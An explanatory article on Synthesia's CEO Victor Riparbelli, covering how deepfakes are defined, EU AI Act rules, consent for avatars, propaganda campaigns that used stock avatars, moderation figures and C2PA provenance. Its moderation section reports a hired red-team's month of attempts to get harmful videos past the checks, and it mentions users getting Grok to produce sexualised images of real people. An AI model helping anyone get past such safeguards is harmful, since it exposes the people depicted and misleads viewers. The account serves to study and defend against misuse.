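# Victor Riparbelli on deepfakes, synthetic media and regulating generative AI

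## Who Riparbelli is, and how he separates synthetic media from deepfakes

Victor Riparbelli is a Danish entrepreneur and the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company he co-founded in 2017. Its software turns a typed script into a video of a lifelike digital presenter. He has since spoken and written often about the misuse of the technology he sells, and in a 2024 interview with Intercom, *The future of filmmaking*, he said he had spent "quite a lot of time" with regulators in the EU and the UK. Much of what he says about law depends on a distinction between synthetic media and deepfakes. He uses "synthetic media" for images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, whatever the purpose, and "deepfake" only for cases where someone uses AI to impersonate another person and do harm.

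### From dubbing to avatars

Riparbelli grew up in Copenhagen and at 17 made money setting up online shops for local businesses, he recalled in Sifted's *Synthesia CEO Victor Riparbelli* (2025). He studied at the IT University of Copenhagen, spent a semester at Stanford and moved to London in 2016 to work in virtual reality. There he met Matthias Niessner, a researcher who had recently published Face2Face, a paper on using AI to manipulate video footage. The two founded Synthesia with Lourdes Agapito, a computer scientist, and Steffen Tjerrild, who had a business background.

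Their first product dubbed existing films. For an anti-malaria campaign, the footballer David Beckham spoke his lines in English, and the software then changed his lip movements to match voiceovers in other languages, according to the trade magazine FEED. A 30-second clip took two PhDs about ten days, Riparbelli said in GV's *Victor Riparbelli*, a 2026 interview published by one of his investors. He also said there that, around 2021, large companies began asking for simpler training and onboarding videos, most of which showed a person talking to the camera. These customers had no film crew and no budget for one. Their alternative was a slide deck, so they could accept picture quality that an advertising agency would have rejected.

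That market made the company large. In January 2026 it raised $200 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation* by Voica (2026), its head of corporate affairs and policy. Its revenue grew 94% to $113.2 million in 2025, but it still made a pre-tax loss of $69.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*. By November 2026 Synthesia was advertising more than 2 million users.

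Customers pay to use an AI avatar, a photorealistic digital person that speaks whatever they type. They can choose a stock avatar from the company's library, which is based on a paid actor, or a personal avatar that reproduces the user. Customers used the two about equally in December 2024, Riparbelli said in TED's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024). Making a personal avatar then required three to four minutes of footage from a webcam, a phone or a studio. He explained that a single photograph was not enough because it doesn't show how someone talks or moves their head. At least some avatars have since come to require less. To make one of a TechCrunch journalist, the company took photographs and recorded about two minutes of speech, according to InternetUA's *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026).

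Once the avatar exists, the user types a script, and one model generates the voice and another the moving picture. Early versions looped a real video and changed only the lips, so the head and hands drifted out of step with the words. Newer models learn from many examples which gestures and expressions go with which speech. Interactive avatars add speech recognition and a language model so that they can answer questions, but as in all the other versions, the person on screen never spoke the lines.

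Malicious fakers want much the same thing from the technology, so Riparbelli has a commercial stake in how "deepfake" is defined. If the word covers any convincing AI video of a real person, his company makes deepfakes for most of the Fortune 100, but if it covers only malicious impersonation, the company makes them only when a customer gets past its controls.

### The argument of the essay

Riparbelli gave the fullest version of his distinction in *On Regulation of Synthetic Media*, an essay on Synthesia's site dated 13 October 2023. No earlier version is known, but the text may be older, since its remark that sharing altered nudes was not yet a crime in the UK would also have fit earlier years.

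Riparbelli begins by calling deepfakes one use of a general technology. Voice assistants, Photoshop, social media filters and video calls all rely on synthetic media, he writes, and he worries that attention to deepfakes will distract regulators from a much larger change in how people make content. To show the scale, he says the consumer app Reface was generating 50 million video memes a month and Synthesia more than 3,000 videos a day. *The Future of Synthetic Media*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together several British regulators, also treats deepfakes as a subset of synthetic media, though it adopts no common definition of deepfakes.

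The technology's early history fits his view less well. Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, told Coda Story that most applications were abusive for the first few years, and that the word "deepfake" spread because people were swapping the faces of non-consenting women into pornography. Fernandez (2021), surveying the legal debate in *Deep fakes*, cites a 2019 count by the detection company Sensity that found 14,678 deepfakes online, and puts the pornographic share at 96 percent. A count of deepfakes leaves out training videos, so these numbers do not contradict Riparbelli's. But his numbers, including the 50 million memes, measure only volume, not how badly a single fake can hurt someone. He seems right about what the technology is, but is less persuasive in suggesting that the public focused on the wrong part of it.

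He also says that many supposed deepfakes contain no AI. The clip of Nancy Pelosi appearing drunk was ordinary footage that had been slowed down. Visual effects studios faked faces without machine learning, and people were making non-consensual pornography with photo editors for decades.

From there he argues that nobody can draw a clean line between AI-made and edited media. It is unclear, for example, whether a Photoshopped picture counts as a deepfake, or a family photo from which a phone has removed a bystander. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) found a similar problem in the EU's rules, calling the line between legitimate processing and manipulation blurry. That alone does not rule out a definition based on technology, since courts manage with plenty of legal categories that have fuzzy edges. Riparbelli's case also depends on a further claim: "It is ultimately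 intent, not the technical details, that defines malicious use". He notes that people forged letters and emails long before AI, and so he wants legislators to target bad intent rather than algorithms.

Scholars and technology firms held similar views. Fernandez surveyed them and found broad agreement on two elements of a deepfake: the use of AI and the creator's intent.

### Four cases under two definitions

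The EU's definition, by contrast, does not mention the maker's purpose. Article 3(60) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deep fake as image, audio or video content, generated or manipulated by AI, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take for genuine or true. The proposal that Fernandez analysed had the word "appreciably" before "resembles", and removing it, if anything, broadens the definition.

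The European Commission has since confirmed the broad reading. Its draft guidelines made a deployer's intention to deceive irrelevant, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. Some in the tech industry hoped for a narrower concept in the final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), but the Commission did not adopt one, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label*.

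The Pelosi video is the best case for Riparbelli's argument. Someone slowed the footage so that Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. Fernandez explains that Facebook's policy at the time covered only the products of AI or machine learning, so the company could not use it against the clip and attached a label instead. Critics thought the label inadequate because a video can go viral before fact-checkers reach it. Twitter's rule covered deceptively altered media, whatever tool was used. Article 3(60) would miss the clip for the same reason that Facebook's policy did.

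The video doesn't fit Riparbelli's definition of a deepfake either. His definition also requires AI, and it requires impersonation, whereas the woman in the footage really was Pelosi. A test of deception would cover the video, but he can apply one only by setting the word "deepfake" aside, which is roughly what he recommends. He told Intercom in early 2024 that some EU proposals would make a deepfake illegal if its maker used AI and acceptable if the maker used conventional visual effects. He was right that the law treats the two differently but overstated the penalty, since Article 50 of the Act requires only disclosure for deep fakes.

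The two definitions mostly agree on selfie filters. Riparbelli does not count them as deepfakes because he sees no bad intent. Under the Commission's guidelines, small technical edits such as adjusting the lighting or reducing noise normally do not create a deepfake either, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*, but more substantial edits need a case-by-case judgement. A filter that reshapes the jaw is therefore harder to classify than one that corrects the colour, which is clearly not a deepfake, and this lends some support to his complaint about unclear lines. The difficulty has little practical effect, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

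Riparbelli and the Commission disagree most sharply about a chief executive's avatar. Suppose an executive agrees to be copied, approves the script and has the avatar present next year's strategy to staff. Riparbelli uses almost exactly this example to explain why people want personal avatars, and by his definition it is the opposite of a deepfake. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, the Commission's examples of deep fakes include a synthetic avatar of a company CEO addressing employees. The executive has consented and so has not been wronged, but employees may still not know whether their boss recorded the message. Riparbelli recognizes that this can matter to an audience, and told TED that his girlfriend would be disappointed to get a love letter from his avatar. He also said that most of his customers, if not almost all, already introduce an avatar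 as an avatar. If so, the Commission's wider definition would require them to change little.

In another case, a stock avatar poses as a news presenter. The actor agreed to appear in the library and the presenter is invented, so the video impersonates no particular person. Read strictly, Riparbelli's definition doesn't cover it. His emphasis on intent does, provided that someone can show the customer meant to mislead. Article 3(60) probably covers it more directly, since the avatar resembles an existing person, the actor, and viewers would take the broadcast for a real one. The case also tests Riparbelli's claim in the essay, for which he gave no figures, that almost all misuse came from open-source projects such as DeepFaceLab and not from commercial products. When his TED interviewer raised past cases of Synthesia avatars spreading misinformation, Riparbelli conceded that a video sometimes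 gets past the company's moderation, but he contested one of the cases. He said a big newspaper had treated that video as propaganda, whereas Synthesia had checked the video's facts and found nothing false.

### Harm without malice

Defining the wrong by intent misses the damage people do without meaning to. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate as a joke may intend no harm but still harm her. A parody can fool thousands once somebody reposts it without the caption. Fernandez reports that philosophers of technology argue a deepfake's power to deceive comes from both its creator's intent and the conditions of its release, and the creator does not always control those conditions.

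Legislators have mostly based their rules on consent or disclosure rather than intent. Among countries with specific laws on synthetic media, some ban deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown and others require disclosure, according to CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also makes consent the test by prohibiting AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. Synthesia itself refuses to make an avatar of anyone without explicit consent, whatever the intent. Riparbelli told TED that this rules out even funny satirical videos of celebrities.

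Riparbelli's definition also benefits toolmakers, because it places the wrong in the user's intent and leaves the tool looking neutral. Reface, the app he cites for scale, draws a very similar line in *Synthetic Media and Deepfakes*, which separates the two terms by intent and attribution. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but Riparbelli does not use the definition to excuse sellers altogether. In the same Synthesia essay, he says that companies should take reasonable steps against misuse, including content moderation and identity checks.

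People who don't sell video software have also reached his conclusion. Ryan Black told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that he worried more about the intent behind disinformation than about deepfake video as such, because a fake need not be sophisticated to be convincing. The International Bar Association's *Synthetic media* reports similar advice that lawmakers should focus on harms, and warns that rules aimed at the technology could impede good uses, such as giving a voice to people whose speech is impaired by ALS.

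Riparbelli could better reply that intent is the right test for blame. Under a criminal law that ignored intent, it would be hard to distinguish the executive with an avatar from a fraudster who cloned the executive's face. Article 3(60) of the European Union's *AI Act* instead triggers a duty to inform the audience, and for satire and art the Act limits that duty to a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Viewers need to know whether a speech really took place, whatever anyone's motives, so the EU can reasonably call the executive's avatar a deep fake without accusing the executive of anything. The disadvantage for Synthesia is mainly the term itself, which most people still hear as an accusation.

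## Consent and content moderation for AI avatars

In his essay, Riparbelli asked companies to take reasonable steps against misuse. He told TED in December 2024 that Synthesia had worked since 2017 under its own ethical framework, the "Three Cs" of consent, control and collaboration. Consent means that the company does not copy anyone without their explicit agreement. Control means content moderation, and the company sets rules on what customers can make and enforces them with software and staff. Only these two can stop a particular video, though collaboration may help the industry. Riparbelli did not explain collaboration, but he mentioned working with Adobe and others on C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (Voica, 2024) adds work with the non-profit Partnership on AI on best practices for synthetic media.

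### Making a personal avatar

Someone who wants a personal avatar must supply footage, prove their identity and consent to being copied before they can generate videos. Riparbelli outlined the identity and consent checks at a Fortune conference in April 2024, according to *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content* (Sloan, 2024). He told TED that the user owns the avatar and that Synthesia will delete it on request.

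The identity check matters because consent offers little protection unless the person giving it is the person in the footage. When Riparbelli told the conference that it was "impossible today" to clone someone on Synthesia from a YouTube video, a personal avatar still required several minutes of footage. Synthesia's *Content & Licensing Policies* now include separate guidance for "photo avatars". If a photograph is enough to make an avatar, the identity check matters more than it did in 2024, because photographs of strangers are much easier to find than suitable footage.

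Riparbelli told TED that Synthesia refuses celebrity satire because the people depicted have not consented. He treats missing consent as an absolute bar, even though the company loses some viral attention, and he did not argue that such videos do harm. The company's moderation rules, which Diaz-Gomes sets out in *Disagreeable Content*, allow customers on an enterprise plan to make political satire with a custom avatar. But satirists seldom get permission from the people they mock, so the consent requirement blocks a legitimate use along with the abusive ones. It probably costs Synthesia little revenue, since its customers mostly want training videos.

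### What a stock actor agrees to

A person can consent to being copied, to a kind of use, such as corporate training, or to a particular script. Someone who makes a personal avatar and types its lines gives all three consents at once, but if somebody else writes the lines, the person may have given only some of them. Riparbelli told TED that executives with avatars can leave their teams to create the content, so an executive may not have read every line. He also imagined a celebrity licensing their likeness to small online shops, which would send customers a thank-you video and pay the celebrity perhaps a dollar per sale. The celebrity could choose the shops but would not need to do much beyond agreeing.

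The gap between agreeing to be copied and approving what the copy says is wider with stock avatars. An actor performs for the camera and licenses their likeness to Synthesia, and customers they have never met write the scripts. The contract and the company's rules determine which kinds of use are allowed, but nobody asks the actor about individual scripts.

Before signing with Synthesia in 2021, the British actor Dan Dewhirst worried about how his avatar might be used. He consulted his agent, his union and lawyers, and the company assured him that the avatar would not be used for illegal or unsavoury purposes, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political…*. Connor Yeates, another British actor, signed a three-year contract for 4,600 euros while sleeping on a friend's sofa, according to *They Sold Their Likeness To AI* (2025), a report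 by the news agency AFP published by NDTV.

### Three propaganda campaigns

The best-documented misuse of Synthesia's avatars took place between late 2022 and February 2023. In late 2022 Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found two videos from a fictitious news outlet, Wolf News. A pro-Chinese influence operation known as Spamouflage was promoting them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In one, a presenter accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence. The other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* explains that the company's analysts first took the presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search then found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, and in one of these the man introduced himself as an avatar. The presenters were "Anna" and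 "Jason" from Synthesia's library. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and neither video had more than 300 views.

The Burkina Faso videos began spreading through WhatsApp groups and Facebook in late January 2023. VICE quoted an avatar who introduced herself as Alisha, a Pan-Africanist, and urged people to support the military government that had taken power in a coup. WhatsApp groups are private, so the videos' reach is hard to measure. Synthesia said in February that it had identified and banned the user.

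The audience was much larger in Venezuela. In about a month, a YouTube channel called House of News Español posted five videos presented by avatars with American accents. One of them, "Noah", told viewers that the media had exaggerated the country's economic troubles. That video had 270,000 views when VICE reported on it, and another, attacking the opposition politician Juan Guaidó, had more than 100,000. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported on 21 February that state television had broadcast the avatars too. A Venezuelan fact-checker told VICE that presenters played the clips straight from tweets, which let them avoid responsibility for the content. He suspected an organised campaign but could not tie it to the government. Synthesia at first would not confirm whether the videos broke its rules. Shortly after VICE published, it said it had banned the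 user and was urgently reviewing its moderation.

Nisos, a security company, later judged that the channel was short-lived and had no significant influence. The campaign still put fictional American journalists on national television using software that cost $30 a month, though it may not have significantly influenced Venezuelan opinion.

Synthesia already had a rule against such videos. According to Graphika, the company said on its website that political content was "not tolerated or approved" and that it screened everything before release. In early February 2023, Riparbelli told VICE that the screening had missed the Burkina Faso videos because the scripts contained no explicit language and a moderator needed "deep contextual understanding" to spot the problem. Voica told AFP in 2025 that there had been a gap in enforcement for propaganda, exaggerated claims and content that was "factually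 accurate but polarizing". Both explanations are believable, and they mean that Synthesia had promised actors more protection than it could deliver.

### What the actors said, and what changed

Far Out reports that Dewhirst called himself "literally the face of fake news" when he saw his avatar presenting a fake news report on Venezuela. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* reports that he was furious, feared he had lost clients and said the episode had damaged his mental health. Mark Torres, a creative director who had also modelled for Synthesia, said he had never felt so "violated and vulnerable" in more than 20 years in the industry. His avatar had promoted military rule in a country he had not known existed. Yeates found that his had promoted Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military leader.

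A Synthesia spokesperson replied that the company explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors when they start working together. The actors had complained about what their avatars were later used to say, not about being copied without their knowledge.

*Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025) sets out the new terms for actors that Synthesia announced in March 2025. Actors still license their likeness for three years in return for a flat fee. The company added a $1 million pool of shares, from which it would grant options to selected actors whose avatars had been popular with customers or had featured in its marketing. Actors can opt out at any time, after which Synthesia deletes the avatar and nobody can use it in new videos. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media advertising, and broadcasting a video requires a separate release.

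The share options go to actors with popular avatars, so an actor whose face appeared in propaganda gets none unless customers also liked the avatar. The opt-out is more useful, but an actor who uses it can't recall a video that has already spread. The limits on advertising and broadcasting do the most for consent, because actors know in advance what kinds of use to expect. Actors elsewhere have had less protection. AFP reported that Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold a year's use of his face and voice to another company, MCM, for $1,000. His avatar later turned up claiming to come from the future and predicting disasters. His contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco.

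None of Synthesia's changes lets actors approve scripts, which would hardly be practical with millions of items a year. The company could let each actor rule out particular subjects, but it has chosen one set of limits for all of them. In its help page *Guide to Content Moderation*, Farley writes that stock avatars can't be used for some topics because the actors "might disagree with certain opinions".

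### Moderation before the video exists

Synthesia checks a customer's script before making the video and can refuse to make it, whereas social networks have usually waited for someone to flag a post before deciding whether to take it down. When a customer clicks "Generate", software compares the script with the company's policies. If it flags something, a human moderator reviews the script and releases or rejects it. A customer whose script is rejected gets an explanation and can appeal. Repeated violations can lead to a ban.

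In June 2026 the company added another moderation step, according to Voica's *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (2026). An AI agent built on tools from Cinder, a moderation company, now rechecks each automated decision and passes a case to a person only when it needs judgement. Cinder's classifiers work in more than 100 languages, according to The Next Web (2026).

Some content is forbidden to everybody. Diaz-Gomes lists fake news, conspiracy theories, climate change denial, defamation, financial scams and attempts to undermine elections, among much else. Other content depends on the avatar and the customer's plan. A customer may report public news or express political opinions only on an enterprise plan, and only with a studio or personal avatar. Stock avatars may still present a company's internal news, such as new hires, if the company has an enterprise plan. (TED's transcript of Riparbelli's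 interview garbles this rule into a ban on news from enterprise customers.)

Voica dates the restrictions on political and news content to Graphika's findings. The restrictions address what went wrong in 2023 fairly directly, since all three campaigns used stock avatars. Today a propagandist would need an enterprise contract and a custom avatar, and customers with both go through "extensive security checks" (Voica, 2025, *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*).

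The rule also shuts out honest users. Riparbelli called it "actually a shame", because NGOs and citizen journalists had been making great content on the platform, but the company had found news too difficult to manage. A small human rights group on a cheap plan now can't report an accurate story, while a large corporation can. Outside testers ran into the same problem in 2024, when Synthesia refused an accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. Voica conceded that the rejection message should have explained the rule more clearly.

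Riparbelli's example of a hard case is a factual video that he says a newspaper treated as propaganda. He gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the newspaper was unfair. He accepted that the video's framing might have steered viewers towards a belief, but said that all communication does that. This is a reasonable defence of the customer, but a weaker defence of using a stock avatar, because an actor can object to fronting a one-sided video even if every sentence in it is true. Voica counted accurate but polarising content among the content that moderation had wrongly allowed.

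### The comparison with Microsoft Word

Riparbelli told TED that checking content before it exists is a strange thing for a software company to do. PowerPoint does not stop anyone from making a slide about how to do something horrible. A school shooter can write a manifesto in Word, and nobody has ever held Microsoft responsible. For older tools, he said, people have put the responsibility on the platform that distributes the result.

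For now, Riparbelli would rather Synthesia be more restrictive than some people find comfortable, and he does not conclude that it should behave like Microsoft. He thinks society is probably right to be extra careful with new technology, and that people may take a different view of how to govern it in 10 or 15 years. He acknowledged that being restrictive could hold back growth and leave an opening for competitors.

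The comparison with Word works fairly well for a personal avatar, where the user supplies both the face and the words. It works less well for avatars from Synthesia's library of real actors, because Synthesia supplies the presenter and has made promises to the actor. A convincing presenter was also much of what the Venezuelan channel was paying for. Riparbelli argues for strict rules because the technology is new, so his argument should weaken as audiences get used to AI video, but the actors' objection will be just as strong in 15 years. If Synthesia ever relaxes its rules, it would make sense to start with personal avatars.

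### Tests and moderation figures

In the most detailed outside test, in 2024, Synthesia hired Risky Business Solutions to spend a month trying to get harmful videos past its checks. The firm's two experts had worked in US intelligence and military influence operations. According to Voica, the system stopped every attempt at polarising news-style content and dubious cryptocurrency promotion. A slightly altered video with COVID-19 misinformation got through because a human moderator mistakenly approved it after the software had flagged it.

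In 2026 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested several AI video tools for an investigation into scams. Voica writes that Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and crypto scams, while several other platforms made all of them. RTBF had no reason to favor Synthesia, so its test is better evidence than one the company arranged, but this summary of the results comes from Synthesia.

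Synthesia also publishes yearly moderation figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Automated removals | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Human reviews | 792,586 | 441,086 or 382,792 |
| Human removals | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals | over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Successful appeals | 21.5% | about 31% |

Voica's 2026 post gives two totals for human reviews in 2025 and does not explain the difference. On either total, people reviewed far fewer items than the year before, while the share that the software removed rose from about 4.8% to 7.3%. Voica presents this as the intended pattern, with software handling the obvious cases and people the difficult ones. But customers who appealed in 2025 won nearly a third of the time, up from about a fifth, so the software may be blocking more legitimate videos. Few customers appeal, however, and those who do probably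 have better cases than most, so the error rate across all removals is likely lower.

The figures can't show how many harmful videos Synthesia failed to catch. A large number of removals could mean good detection or many attempts. To estimate how many were missed, someone would have to recheck a random sample of approved videos.

### Does misuse mostly come from open-source tools?

In an essay dated October 2023, Riparbelli blamed almost all misuse on open-source projects such as DeepFaceLab, which he called "almost impossible to regulate". He said almost all of the largest commercial platforms either moderated content or tightly limited what users could do. By then, propagandists had used his own product in three campaigns. Those campaigns do not refute his claim about almost all misuse, which was plausible for face-swapped pornography, the majority of the deepfakes that Sensity counted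 in 2019.

The claim that fakers work almost entirely with open-source software is much harder to defend now. In March 2024 Synthesia's own head of policy warned about unscrupulous overseas apps in an article headlined *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*. In 2025 an AFP journalist got an avatar on a rival platform to say outrageous things, and RTBF's results followed. DW advises viewers checking for a fake newscast to look first for the watermarks of tools such as Google's Veo and Synthesia, which would be of little use if the claim were true.

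The clearest counterexample is the controversy in early 2026 over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. Grok is a commercial product from a large company that could have refused the requests.

Open-source and commercial tools are also less separate than Riparbelli suggested. According to *Deepfakes*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, easy-to-use deepfake apps are often built on open-source software. Someone who abuses such an app is using both kinds of tool, and the company behind it can still check what its customers ask for. Nobody can do that for a person running DeepFaceLab on a home computer. If Riparbelli had been right about where misuse comes from, moderation at the point of creation could have prevented very little of it. The growth of commercial misuse therefore counts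 against his claim but strengthens the case for his company's moderation.

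## Elections, public trust and proving where a video came from

Synthesia's moderation can't stop fakes made with other tools. For those, Riparbelli relies partly on the public, who he thinks should doubt online video by default and learn about AI by using it, and partly on technology that records where a file came from. Elections are a hard test for this approach, because voters may have only days or hours to check a clip.

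### What he has said about elections

Riparbelli has said a lot about disinformation but little about elections specifically. *Deep fakes get respectable* (Romanek, 2019) reports that he thought fears about deepfakes were mostly overblown. He said that most online propaganda changes the context of real material. For example, an editor can make someone look stupid by leaving three seconds of silence after they speak. In 2021 he told the language-industry podcast Slator that people could certainly use the technology to fake politicians' speeches, but he put ordinary business uses at 99.99% of the total, without giving a source. His Synthesia essay lists "meddling in our democracy" among abuses that are already crimes, but doesn't discuss any particular election.

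He sounded more worried in 2024. At the start of the year, he told Intercom that misuse was already happening and would get worse. At the Fortune conference that April, a reporter brought up a fake audio clip in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to criticise pro-Palestinian marches. In Sloan's account, Mati Staniszewski of the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs explained how the public might verify a message from Khan. Riparbelli said more generally that any new technology brings years in which people work out what is right and wrong.

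The company's election plan came from Voica. Synthesia's *Preparing for the global elections cycle of 2024 and beyond* (2024) restates the limits on political and news content and reports that the trust and safety team makes up 10% of staff. Riparbelli has made no known detailed comment on the US midterms of November 2026. In June 2026 he told G7 leaders that "we spend too much energy thinking about the worst case", according to Synthesia's *Victor Riparbelli attends G7 AI lunch in Évian* (2026).

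Riparbelli's main reassurance is that deception is older than AI, a point he also makes in his essay. He told Intercom that Photoshop has let people alter pictures for many years. Not everyone can spot an altered photograph, but most people are suspicious of one that looks too good to be true, and he thinks they will have to treat video the same way. The comparison is reasonable, but people who doubted a photograph could often look for video of the same event. He told TED in December 2024 that people would go back to fully trusting only what happened in front of them, but voters can't see most of an election campaign in person.

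### Presuming that video is fiction

In the TED interview he predicted that people would soon "presume that everything is fiction" online, and he thought this would be a good thing. If a random account tweets that a world war has begun, he said, most readers assume it is false and look for another source. He thought viewers should likewise start by doubting a video, then ask who made it, when, and whether the source is reputable.

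The advice to check sources has plenty of support. The World Economic Forum's *Why humanity must learn to trust differently in the GenAI era* (2026) recommends "verification literacy", or understanding how information becomes trustworthy instead of judging it by appearance. Presuming that video is fiction is riskier, because it also helps people deny real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit, although thousands of people had been there. The Journalist's Resource's *How AI deepfakes threaten the 2024 elections* suggests that the narrative around deepfakes may damage elections more than the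 deepfakes themselves.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but it mostly failed when participants had seen video. That is good news, but the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common. If people come to treat video as they treat a stranger's tweet, as Riparbelli hopes, the denial may start to work against video too.

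General warnings have a similar drawback. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made them more likely to call real videos fake and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

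The harm from default doubt depends on how much of what people see is real. Suppose a voter's feed holds 95 genuine clips and 5 fakes, and a warning leads the voter to reject an extra tenth of each. On average, the voter rejects 9.5 more genuine clips and only 0.5 more fakes. Default doubt would make more sense in a feed that was mostly fake, which may be the future Riparbelli has in mind, but people would still need a way to recognise the genuine clips.

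### How a C2PA record works

Riparbelli has called for provenance, or proof of where a video came from, since at least 2019. He told Slator that it interested him more than deepfake detectors, which he did not expect to work. By March 2024, Synthesia had begun experimenting with C2PA records on its platform.

Suppose a candidate's campaign finishes a 30-second advert in an editing program that supports C2PA, and one scene uses an AI avatar.

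1. When the campaign exports the advert, the program writes a set of statements about it, such as the date, the edits and the fact that a generative model made one scene. If the source clips had C2PA records of their own, the program can include those.
2. The program calculates a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the picture or sound.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority ties that key to the signer, which may be the software company and not the campaign. The program then embeds the whole signed record in the video file.
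4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature, and whether the certificate came from an authority on its list of trusted ones.

If an opponent changes the candidate's words in a video but leaves the record of its origin in place, the video fails the check against that record. The opponent can avoid the check by deleting the record.

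The campaign can also lose the record even if no opponent interferes. When it posts the advert, the social network compresses the video into several sizes. This changes the bits, so the old hash no longer matches, and many platforms discard such records anyway. A platform could check the record before compressing the video, show viewers a label and sign a new record that refers to the old one. But when The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with C2PA records to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real. A supporter who records the advert from a phone screen and sends it to a WhatsApp group also creates a new file without the record.

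Invisible watermarks can partly fix this. They can survive compression, and software can use them to find a copy of the lost record online. Voica's election plan described them as "further down the line".

A valid record shows only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, though many viewers might assume it proves more. A campaign can therefore properly sign an advert full of lies. The signature itself can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked the C2PA certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not captured.

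### The global registry

Riparbelli described C2PA to TED as a way to fingerprint and watermark content, then outlined a more ambitious scheme. Creators would register each photograph or video in a "global database of all the world's content", perhaps on a blockchain. He hates the word "blockchain" but likes that the technology makes records hard to alter. When somebody uploaded a video, YouTube would look it up in the database and tell viewers, for example, that Victor created it in 2019 with Photoshop and Synthesia.

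C2PA has no such central database and needs no blockchain. Its records are normally embedded in the files, whereas the registry would have to recognise the video itself. Riparbelli described a similar idea in the Slator interview as a "Shazam for video", after the app that identifies songs. A viewer might learn that a clip was 97% the same as one the BBC had uploaded six months earlier, and could click through to the original. This would work even after a platform had removed the embedded record. It would also help with the kind of propaganda he considered most common in 2019, since a viewer could see what came before and after a misleading excerpt.

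Recognition at that scale is difficult. A forensics expert who helped build PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for finding known images of child sexual abuse, told Scientific American that matching works fairly well for those images because the same files keep circulating. But he said an abuser can make 100 new sexual images with AI in 30 seconds. This objection applies mainly to a list of known fakes. Riparbelli's registry would list legitimate content, so a new fake would have no entry.

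The registry's effect then depends on how people treat videos without an entry. Riparbelli expects unverified content to stand out. That would include a protester's phone footage and a waiter's secret recording of a candidate at a private dinner, and the people who made them may have good reasons not to register them. If people doubt videos by default, the registry could give politicians an easy way to dismiss recordings that embarrass them.

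A blockchain would not solve this. It makes old entries hard to change but doesn't verify them, so if a thief registered someone else's video first, the false entry would be hard to remove. Someone would also have to decide who may register content and who settles disputes. Riparbelli has long accepted that no company can do this alone, and told Romanek that provenance needed "several different parties". The international standards bodies IEC, ISO and ITU now work together on multimedia authenticity, according to ITU's *Building trust in AI-generated media*.

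### Does using AI video teach people to spot fakes?

Riparbelli's third argument, and the one he has made most consistently, is that people learn about AI content by seeing and using it. In 2021 he told Slator that exposure was the most important form of education. Synthesia had just run a campaign that let people create a personalised message from the footballer Lionel Messi. He said four million people had used it and all knew that the video wasn't real. In his essay he calls consuming and creating AI content "the best way to educate the public at scale". At the G7 lunch he promised to provide 75 million workers with interactive video tools by 2030, and said that the more people work with such tools in the open, "the better their instinct becomes for spotting the harmful uses".

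The Messi campaign probably taught people that a convincing fake is possible, but recognising one is a different skill. In Samsung Next's *Q&A*, an undated interview from Synthesia's early years, Riparbelli said that about 80% of viewers in focus groups could not tell that they were watching a synthetic video, though they could see it once somebody told them.

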